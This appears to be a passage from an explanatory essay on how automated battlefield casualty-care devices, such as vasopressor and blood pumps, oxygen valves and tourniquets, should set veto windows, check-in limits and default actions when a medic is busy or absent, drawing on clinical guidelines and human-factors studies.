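With the vest and Sedasys, a patient's failure to respond strengthens the case for acting, because the patients who need the action are the least able to respond. ZOLL's *LifeVest Wearable Defibrillator Emergency Patient Management* tells emergency crews that only the patient should press the buttons. If a bystander pressed them, the vest would withhold the shock from an unconscious patient.

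A medic's silence gives almost no information of this kind, because she is about as likely to be busy when the pump is right as when it is wrong. Suppose the pump's dose is right 80% of the time, and she has the 9.5% chance calculated earlier of noticing a 30-second countdown. If she vetoes every mistake she notices, her silence raises the chance that the dose is right from 80% to 81.5%. If she is absent, it stays at 80%. If a designer copied the vest's countdown but gave the veto to the medic, the pump would still wait before acting, but there would be much less reason to trust silence.

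### Which parallels hold when the device asks a medic

The AED results are the most applicable to casualty care devices because they involve one person approving treatment for another. They suggest that approval can be quick on average while a few patients still wait far too long. They are less informative about cases where nobody is present, because someone had to be there to attach the pads.

The insulin pump's rule carries over only to treatments that the device can safely interrupt. A pump could pause extra fluid for a casualty whose blood pressure has recovered, whatever the reason for the medic's silence, but stopping norepinephrine suddenly is dangerous. The reasoning behind the two-hour limit applies to both treatments. The designers had to compare the harm of continuing a drug with the harm of stopping it, and the result depended on the drug.

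A casualty's device could also question the casualty. If a soldier who had been answering prompts stopped responding, this could be an early sign of shock or a head injury, and the device could notice it even with no medic there. But he may have taken a strong painkiller, lost his hearing in the blast or injured both hands. His silence would be a reason to check his other signs, though it would be much weaker evidence for treatment than a vest wearer's silence during a dangerous heart rhythm.

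The vest's held button has no simple equivalent either, since a medic can't keep her thumb on a pump while she clears another casualty's airway. She would have to press once and leave. If she vetoed a dose when the soldier's blood pressure was 62 and the pressure later fell to 45, her veto would still block the dose, although she had never seen the lower reading.

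## Setting defaults and time limits for a busy or absent medic

A device that treats casualties needs two timers, one for the veto window and one for the check-in limit. The check-in timer restarts whenever a person confirms the treatment. Designers should set the two separately because treatment has not started when the veto window ends, but the patient may depend on it by the time the check-in limit ends.

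A device's action when a time limit expires matters at least as much as the length of the limit. Suppose a soldier's norepinephrine pump starts the drug unless the medic vetoes it within 30 seconds, then stops it after 30 minutes unless the medic confirms it. If the medic is dead, the pump will start the drug and stop it half an hour later. The soldier's blood pressure may then crash, although neither his condition nor the medic's has changed.

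A veto also needs to expire. It could lapse once the patient's blood pressure falls 5 mmHg below what it was when the medic cancelled the dose, and the pump would then announce the dose again.

### When a clock runs out

The table lists six things a device can do when nobody has responded, and when each is dangerous.

| Action | After a veto window | After a check-in limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the alarm | Dangerous if the patient is getting worse quickly, because it delays treatment again | Dangerous if nobody can hear it, because treatment continues unchecked |
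| Call someone else | Dangerous if the device waits for a call that may never connect | Dangerous if the person who answers can't examine the patient and assumes all is well |
| Hold the present dose | The same as waiting, if the present dose is zero | Dangerous if the dose was wrong or the patient's needs change |
| Give a bounded dose | Dangerous if even a small dose could do harm, or if the patient needs far more | Dangerous if the device has no plan for reaching the limit |
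| Taper | Doesn't apply, because nothing is running | Dangerous if the patient still needs the drug or the sensor has failed |
| Stop | Cancels the action, which is dangerous if delay could kill | Dangerous if the patient depends on the treatment |

A device could sound an alarm five minutes before a check-in limit, call a second medic at the limit and hold the dose in the meantime.

A device shouldn't stop norepinephrine abruptly when a check-in limit expires. Guideline Central's copy of the US label, *LEVOPHED (NOREPINEPHRINE BITARTRATE) injection, solution, concentrate*, warns against stopping the drug suddenly, and Pfizer, which sells it, tells clinicians to reduce the flow gradually.

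Norepinephrine wears off so fast that even brief disturbances to an infusion matter. Intensive-care pumps hold the drug in small syringes that nurses replace several times a day. Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults* that interruptions during these changeovers can make blood pressure unstable. Cour, Bénet and colleagues (2016) followed 764 changeovers in 118 patients in *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*. Although automated pumps did the switching, blood pressure changed by more than 25% within half an hour in 114 changeovers (15%).

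Blood pressure rose in 83 of the 114 cases and fell in 31. The typical fall was about a third, which would take the soldier from 65 mmHg to about 44. Half of the 114 cases followed a change in the drug's concentration, which a field pump could avoid by using only one concentration. Most of the patients had septic shock rather than bleeding, and none had a cardiac arrest that the researchers blamed on a changeover. Stopping the drug completely would presumably be worse than a changeover.

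The syringe also limits the time between check-ins, even though nobody chose that limit. At 2 ml an hour, a 60 ml syringe lasts 30 hours, but if the pump raises the dose tenfold, it lasts only three hours. The display should therefore show how long the drug and the battery will last, as well as when the next check-in is due.

Continuing the drug can be just as harmful. It can hide bleeding and, according to its label, kill tissue if it leaks out of the vein. Pfizer advises clinicians to suspect hidden loss of blood volume if a patient doesn't respond to the drug.

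When the check-in limit for a vasopressor expires, the pump could reasonably keep giving the drug, up to a maximum dose, and alert more people. If the patient's blood pressure stays up, the pump could try a small dose reduction every ten minutes and reverse it if the pressure falls.

Without a working sensor, the pump can't see the effect of a reduction, so it should hold the dose. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a device that loses its sensor notifies the user and continues at a preset level. That is the nearest thing to an established expiry rule, although the guidance isn't binding and the example concerns a fault rather than an unanswered request. (CRUISE's backup rule, which treats when the signal disappears, may be better early in resuscitation.)

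### How long a veto window should be

Let R be the time a person needs to notice an announcement, understand it and respond, and S the longest the patient can safely wait. A veto window of length W is useful only if

R ≤ W ≤ S

R should be long enough to cover most responses. If designers use the average response time, roughly half of responses will come too late. They could instead time medics in realistic exercises and set R to the time within which 90% respond. Setting S requires clinical judgment because the harm from waiting usually builds up gradually.

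This rule is a proposal, but it has some official support. For backup modes that need a person to respond, FDA recommends that manufacturers consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. It also recommends verifying that users can perform the task.

R can exceed three minutes when the medic is treating someone else. CoTCCC's *Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) Guidelines* (2026), the US military's standard for battlefield first aid, recommends at least three minutes of direct pressure after packing a wound with a clotting dressing. Suppose a medic starts pressing just as the pump across the room announces a dose. If she needs 20 seconds to reach the pump, 20 seconds to check the soldier and five seconds to press the button, R is at least 3 minutes 45 seconds.

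If doctors judge that a soldier with a blood pressure of 50 mmHg shouldn't wait more than two minutes for a drug, no veto window is both long enough for the medic to reach him and short enough to be safe. A 30-second window would end before the medic could get there, and a four-minute window would delay the drug too long. But four minutes would work well for a burn patient's hourly fluid change, which can wait half an hour.

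Designers can sometimes shorten R instead of lengthening the window. With a button on her wrist and a spoken message in her ear, the medic might be able to veto within 30 seconds without leaving another patient. That would help if she had information the pump lacked, for example that she had just given the soldier a dose by hand, but it wouldn't help her find a leaking dressing.

When R is longer than S, the veto offers no real protection, and someone has to decide in advance whether the device may act. A short countdown still gives the device time to recheck its reading, but designers shouldn't count it as human supervision.

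The check-in limit should also be shorter than the time in which an unnoticed fault could do serious harm. A pump that wrongly gives fluid at 50 ml a minute takes ten minutes to give half a litre, so a medic nearby might catch it at a five-minute check. The US Army controller in *Supervisory Algorithm for Autonomous Hemodynamic Management Systems* can pump 1,200 ml a minute, which delivers the same half litre in 25 seconds, so only a cap on the volume can protect the patient from a fault at that speed.

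### Defaults by treatment

The right default depends on whether someone can undo the treatment, how quickly a mistake or a delay does harm, how reliable the sensor is and how scarce the supply is.

Oxygen is the easiest treatment to automate because a valve can close as quickly as it opens. CoTCCC notes that most combat casualties don't need extra oxygen, and that finger sensor readings may be misleading in shock or severe cold. A false low reading could cause the device to empty the cylinder, so it needs a maximum flow.

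Salt solution cannot be removed once it has been given. CoTCCC lists only blood products as its preferred fluids for haemorrhagic shock, so a pump that automatically gave salt solution to a bleeding soldier would depart from the guidelines. For burns covering more than 20% of the body, however, the guidelines recommend starting fluid as soon as the patient has a line, at a rate that depends on the size of the burn.

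A blood transfusion also can't be undone, and blood is scarcer, but a bleeding patient may die without it. CoTCCC allows medics to give blood under an approved protocol. They reassess the casualty after each unit and stop when he has a pulse at the wrist, a clearer mind or a systolic pressure of 100 mmHg. A pump can measure the pressure, but it would need a person or more sensors to check the wrist pulse and mental state.

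Starting a vasopressor is a bigger decision than adjusting its dose. Pfizer tells clinicians to correct low blood volume before starting norepinephrine, and a pump can't determine from blood pressure alone whether anyone has done that. Starting the drug should therefore need a person's approval, given at the time or in advance. The pump can then make small dose adjustments itself.

Sedatives and opioids can stop a patient's breathing within minutes. If breathing slows, CoTCCC tells medics to reposition the airway and, if that fails, to ventilate the patient, but an infusion pump can do neither. Untreated pain may be severe, but it is much less likely to kill a casualty than an overdose with nobody there. Withholding sedation is riskier for a casualty already sedated on a ventilator, because he could wake and pull out his breathing tube.

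An aortic balloon is the hardest case. A surgeon or other trained provider threads it into the body's main artery and inflates it, which slows or stops bleeding further down but starves the organs there of blood. *Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta (REBOA) for Hemorrhagic Shock* (Shackelford, Russo and colleagues, 2025) limits complete blockage to 60 minutes, and ideally to less than 30 in the chest. Newer balloons that let some blood past can stay inflated for about two hours in the chest or four lower down. Teams often go over time, and in a trauma registry the guideline cites, 63% of chest-level blockages lasted more than 30 minutes.

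Deflating the balloon is also dangerous, because blood pressure can collapse. Shackelford and colleagues recommend giving enough blood first, then removing about 1 ml of fluid a minute from the balloon. With a complete-blockage balloon, removing as little as 0.2 ml can change the flow past it by about 10%. If the time limit expires with nobody there, the patient could die whether the balloon stays inflated or is deflated. The guideline calls for a trained provider to stay with the patient and for quick access to surgery, so anyone planning to inflate the balloon should first consider whether the medic might be absent later.

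An established rule for tourniquets covers a missing medic. CoTCCC recommends replacing a tourniquet with a dressing, preferably within two hours, if the casualty isn't in shock, someone can watch the wound closely, and the limb isn't amputated. After two hours, soldiers without medical training should leave the tourniquet on unless medical personnel direct them to try replacing it. *Standardizing Tourniquet Reassessment and Conversion Across TCCC Tiers* explains that the two-hour boundary is meant to let more people remove unnecessary tourniquets.

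Leaving a tourniquet on too long also does harm. A presentation from the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma (AAST) describes a Ukrainian whose only wound was a minor fragment injury to the forearm. His evacuation took so long that the tourniquet stayed on for 11.5 hours, and surgeons had to amputate the arm. But a device that loosened a tourniquet at the wrong moment could let someone bleed to death in minutes. Tightening is safer to automate. In bench tests on a silicone arm, the Army's supervisory algorithm checked every 15 seconds for a loose tourniquet and retightened it without waiting for approval.

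In the table below, the two middle columns are proposals, except for the tourniquet rule. The last column gives the established practice behind each.

| Treatment | If nobody answers a request | If a check-in limit expires | Established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Act, up to a maximum flow | Continue within the maximum and call for help | Give oxygen for low readings, and to keep saturation at 92% or more after brain injury (CoTCCC) |
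| Salt solution for bleeding | Wait | Give no more | Use blood products (CoTCCC) |
| Salt solution for burns | Act, at the standard starting rate | Hold the rate, up to a total limit | Start early at a rate based on burn size (CoTCCC) |
| Blood | Act, for one connected unit | Finish the unit, then wait | Reassess after each unit (CoTCCC) |
| Vasopressor | Wait to start, unless a standing order applies; adjust automatically once running | Continue within a maximum dose; taper only while pressure holds | Correct low blood volume first and withdraw gradually (Pfizer) |
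| Sedative or opioid | Wait | Give no more, unless the patient is on a ventilator | Monitor airway and breathing closely (CoTCCC) |
| Aortic balloon | Wait | No safe automatic action, so call for help well before the limit | Keep a trained provider with the patient (Shackelford and colleagues) |
| Tourniquet release | Wait | Leave it on | The same, without medical oversight (CoTCCC) |

### Changing the default when the medic leaves

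A device could wait while the medic is at the patient's side and act once she has gone. This would require a way to determine whether she is present. She could select the mode by hand or declare that she is leaving, or the device could infer her absence from inactivity.

Selecting the mode by hand avoids surprises, but busy people may not do it. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had 17 students control the water levels in simulated reservoirs while watching a set of gauges that a computer could take over. When the students decided for themselves when to hand over the gauges, they used the computer less than under most of the other arrangements, and no more often when the main task became harder. Their hit rate on the gauges was 86%, compared with 95% when the computer took over whenever their performance on any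 of the tasks slipped. The scoring partly explains this, because the students earned points for handling the gauges themselves.

Automatic switching also caused what engineers call mode confusion, in which the students sometimes responded to gauges that the computer was already handling. This happened on 1.4% of automated screen updates when the students controlled the switching, 6.1% when the computer turned the automation on, and 9.4% when it turned it both on and off, although a tone and a label announced every change the computer made. In a second experiment, the students made fewer of these errors when the computer signalled them to make the switch themselves than when it turned the automation on for them.

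Mode confusion could give a casualty a double dose. Suppose a blood pump classifies the medic as absent and gives a unit of blood. She comes back thinking the pump is still waiting for her approval, and connects another unit by hand.

Letting people choose how much to automate doesn't necessarily keep them alert. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) trained 16 laboratory employees to run a simulated chemical plant in four ways. The table shows how many seconds the plant spent outside its limits in the minute after a routine change and in the minute after a pump or its automation failed.

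| Version | After a routine change | After a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Computer proposes, operator approves | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Operator chooses which parts to automate | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Fully automatic, operator can override | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The participants rated the adaptable version, in which they chose what to automate, as the most stable and least complex. It performed much better than the approval version in routine operation but worse after a fault. If every second outside the limits does equal harm, full automation is best when fewer than 20% of events are faults, and the adaptable version is best when between 20% and 48% are. Above 48%, approval or manual control is better. These thresholds are rough because they come from averages for a small group, without significance tests. All the participants were watching the screen, so the experiment did not test what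 happens when the operator has left.

Inactivity is unreliable evidence that a medic has left, because she may not touch the pump for three minutes while she presses on a wound. A radio tag on her vest would be better evidence, but it would still show her as present if she were unconscious beside the patient. The pump could be set to treat her as gone only when her tag is missing and an alarm goes unanswered. An unanswered alarm alone would be weaker evidence, perhaps enough for the pump to adjust oxygen, where an error does little harm, but not to give blood.

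The medic could signal her absence more clearly by pressing a "leaving" button. Before she confirms, the screen would show what the pump will do without her. She may be shot before she can press it, so the device still needs a rule for unanswered alarms.

When the medic returns, the pump should show its current mode, what it has given and why. It should stay in that mode until she changes it. FDA recommends making mode changes clear to the user. It also recommends that a device prompt the user to enter any treatment given by hand before it resumes automatic control, so that its safety limits account for those doses.

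Militaries have no settled practice for setting these defaults and time limits. MTEC's *Semi-autonomous Procedural Support*, from a consortium that develops medical technology for the US military, describes the goal of building robots that a remote operator controls when the connection is good and that fall back on "autonomous safeguards" when no operator is available. In *The Medical Autonomous Care & Autonomous Movement (MACAM) Consortium*, Poropatich, Gomez and colleagues describe ongoing workshops to refine how people should supervise autonomous care.

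### Standing orders and dose caps

A standing order lets a medic give a treatment under stated conditions without calling a doctor. Many of CoTCCC's recommendations are specific enough to serve as one. For example, if a casualty with a head injury shows signs that the swollen brain is shifting inside the skull, a medic can give 250 ml of concentrated salt solution over at least ten minutes. The medic can repeat the dose once, after 20 minutes, if there is no response.

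One proposal is to give a device similar authority. A doctor could write the order in advance, and the medic could activate it when she connects the pump. She would then approve the treatment after examining the patient, rather than while pressing on someone else's wound. But her examination would go out of date, so the order should expire, or require a fresh check, after a set time.

Drug orders written for medics may be unsafe for machines to follow. CoTCCC allows 25 mg of intravenous ketamine every 30 minutes as needed, until the pain eases or the casualty's eyes start to flicker. It sets no maximum number of doses, because a medic checks the patient before each one. A pump that followed only the interval would give 48 doses in a day, or 1,200 mg.

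An order for a device therefore needs to spell out more. For blood, it might contain these rules, with invented numbers:

- Start if the mean pressure stays below 55 mmHg for 20 seconds and a second sensor agrees.
- Give the connected unit at no more than 50 ml a minute.
- Stop early if the systolic pressure reaches 100 mmHg.
- Give no second unit until a person has examined the casualty.

FDA recommends considering caps on the dose, how fast it changes and the total given, including any amount the body hasn't yet responded to. Including that amount matters for slow-acting treatments. If a drug takes five minutes to work and the pump adds a dose every minute, the patient will have received five doses before the first takes effect.

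A fluid pump can stop when it reaches its total limit, but a vasopressor pump should keep running at its maximum dose. In both cases the device should raise an alarm, preferably before it reaches the limit. FDA recommends telling the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. It also recommends showing how much the device has given, because automatic treatment can keep a reading normal so that the ordinary monitor alarm doesn't sound.

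A cap on blood can also protect other casualties, because without one a patient whom only a surgeon can save could use up the whole supply. When pressure rises at less than half the expected speed, which suggests bleeding, the Army's controller goes to its maximum flow. In the bench tests, the simulated internal bleed was 240 ml a minute, so a half-litre unit would replace about two minutes of bleeding.

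### One medic and four casualties

Suppose a medic has four casualties, with invented readings and times:

- A has a groin wound. One unit of blood is ready under the standing order above, and he is on a low dose of norepinephrine with a 30-minute check-in limit.
- B has wounds in the chest and shoulder, and an automatic oxygen valve with a maximum flow of 8 litres a minute.
- C has burns over 40% of his body and receives fluid at 400 ml an hour.
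- D has a forearm wound and a tourniquet that has been on for an hour and 40 minutes.

In the right-hand column, the medic leaves just before minute 0 and doesn't come back. The check after each unit of blood and the tourniquet rule are established practice, but the rules for what the devices do on their own are proposals.

| Minute | Event | Medic busy nearby | Medic gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's shoulder is bleeding | She packs it and presses until minute 3 | It keeps bleeding |
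| 1 | A's pressure falls | The pump rechecks the reading and starts the blood | The same |
| 2 | B's oxygen falls | The valve opens to its maximum | The same |
| 4 | A's dressing is leaking | She repacks it and presses until minute 8 | It keeps leaking |
| 6 | B's oxygen is still low | An alarm sounds; at minute 8 she finds air trapped in his chest and releases it with a needle | An alarm sounds and the device calls a remote medic, but B gets worse |
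| 10 | C's fluid needs a small increase | She approves it at minute 13 | It stays at 400 ml an hour |
| 11 | A's unit of blood runs out | At minute 12 she finds a good pulse, so he needs no more, and confirms the norepinephrine | The pump doesn't start a second unit |
| 20 | D's tourniquet reaches two hours | She replaced it with a dressing at minute 18 | It stays on |
| 25 | A's original check-in limit expires | Nothing, because she confirmed the drug at minute 12 | The drug continues within its maximum and the pump calls for help |

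If every device had waited for approval, the busy medic would have started A's blood when she reached him at minute 4. Acting by default therefore gets him blood about three minutes sooner. With the medic gone, it gets him one unit instead of none.

But it doesn't stop his bleeding or release the air in B's chest. B's valve could also empty a 400-litre cylinder in 50 minutes without solving the problem. A device might help most by asking D, who is awake and has one good arm, to press on A's wound.

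The rule against a second unit is also questionable once the medic has gone. It protects the supply for other casualties, but if nobody else there needs blood, saving it may achieve nothing. If A is losing 50 ml a minute, another unit replaces ten minutes of bleeding. That could save him if a vehicle is 15 minutes away, but probably not if it is six hours away. The standing order could therefore allow the second unit when the medic has declared she is leaving, no other casualty needs it, and evacuation is close.
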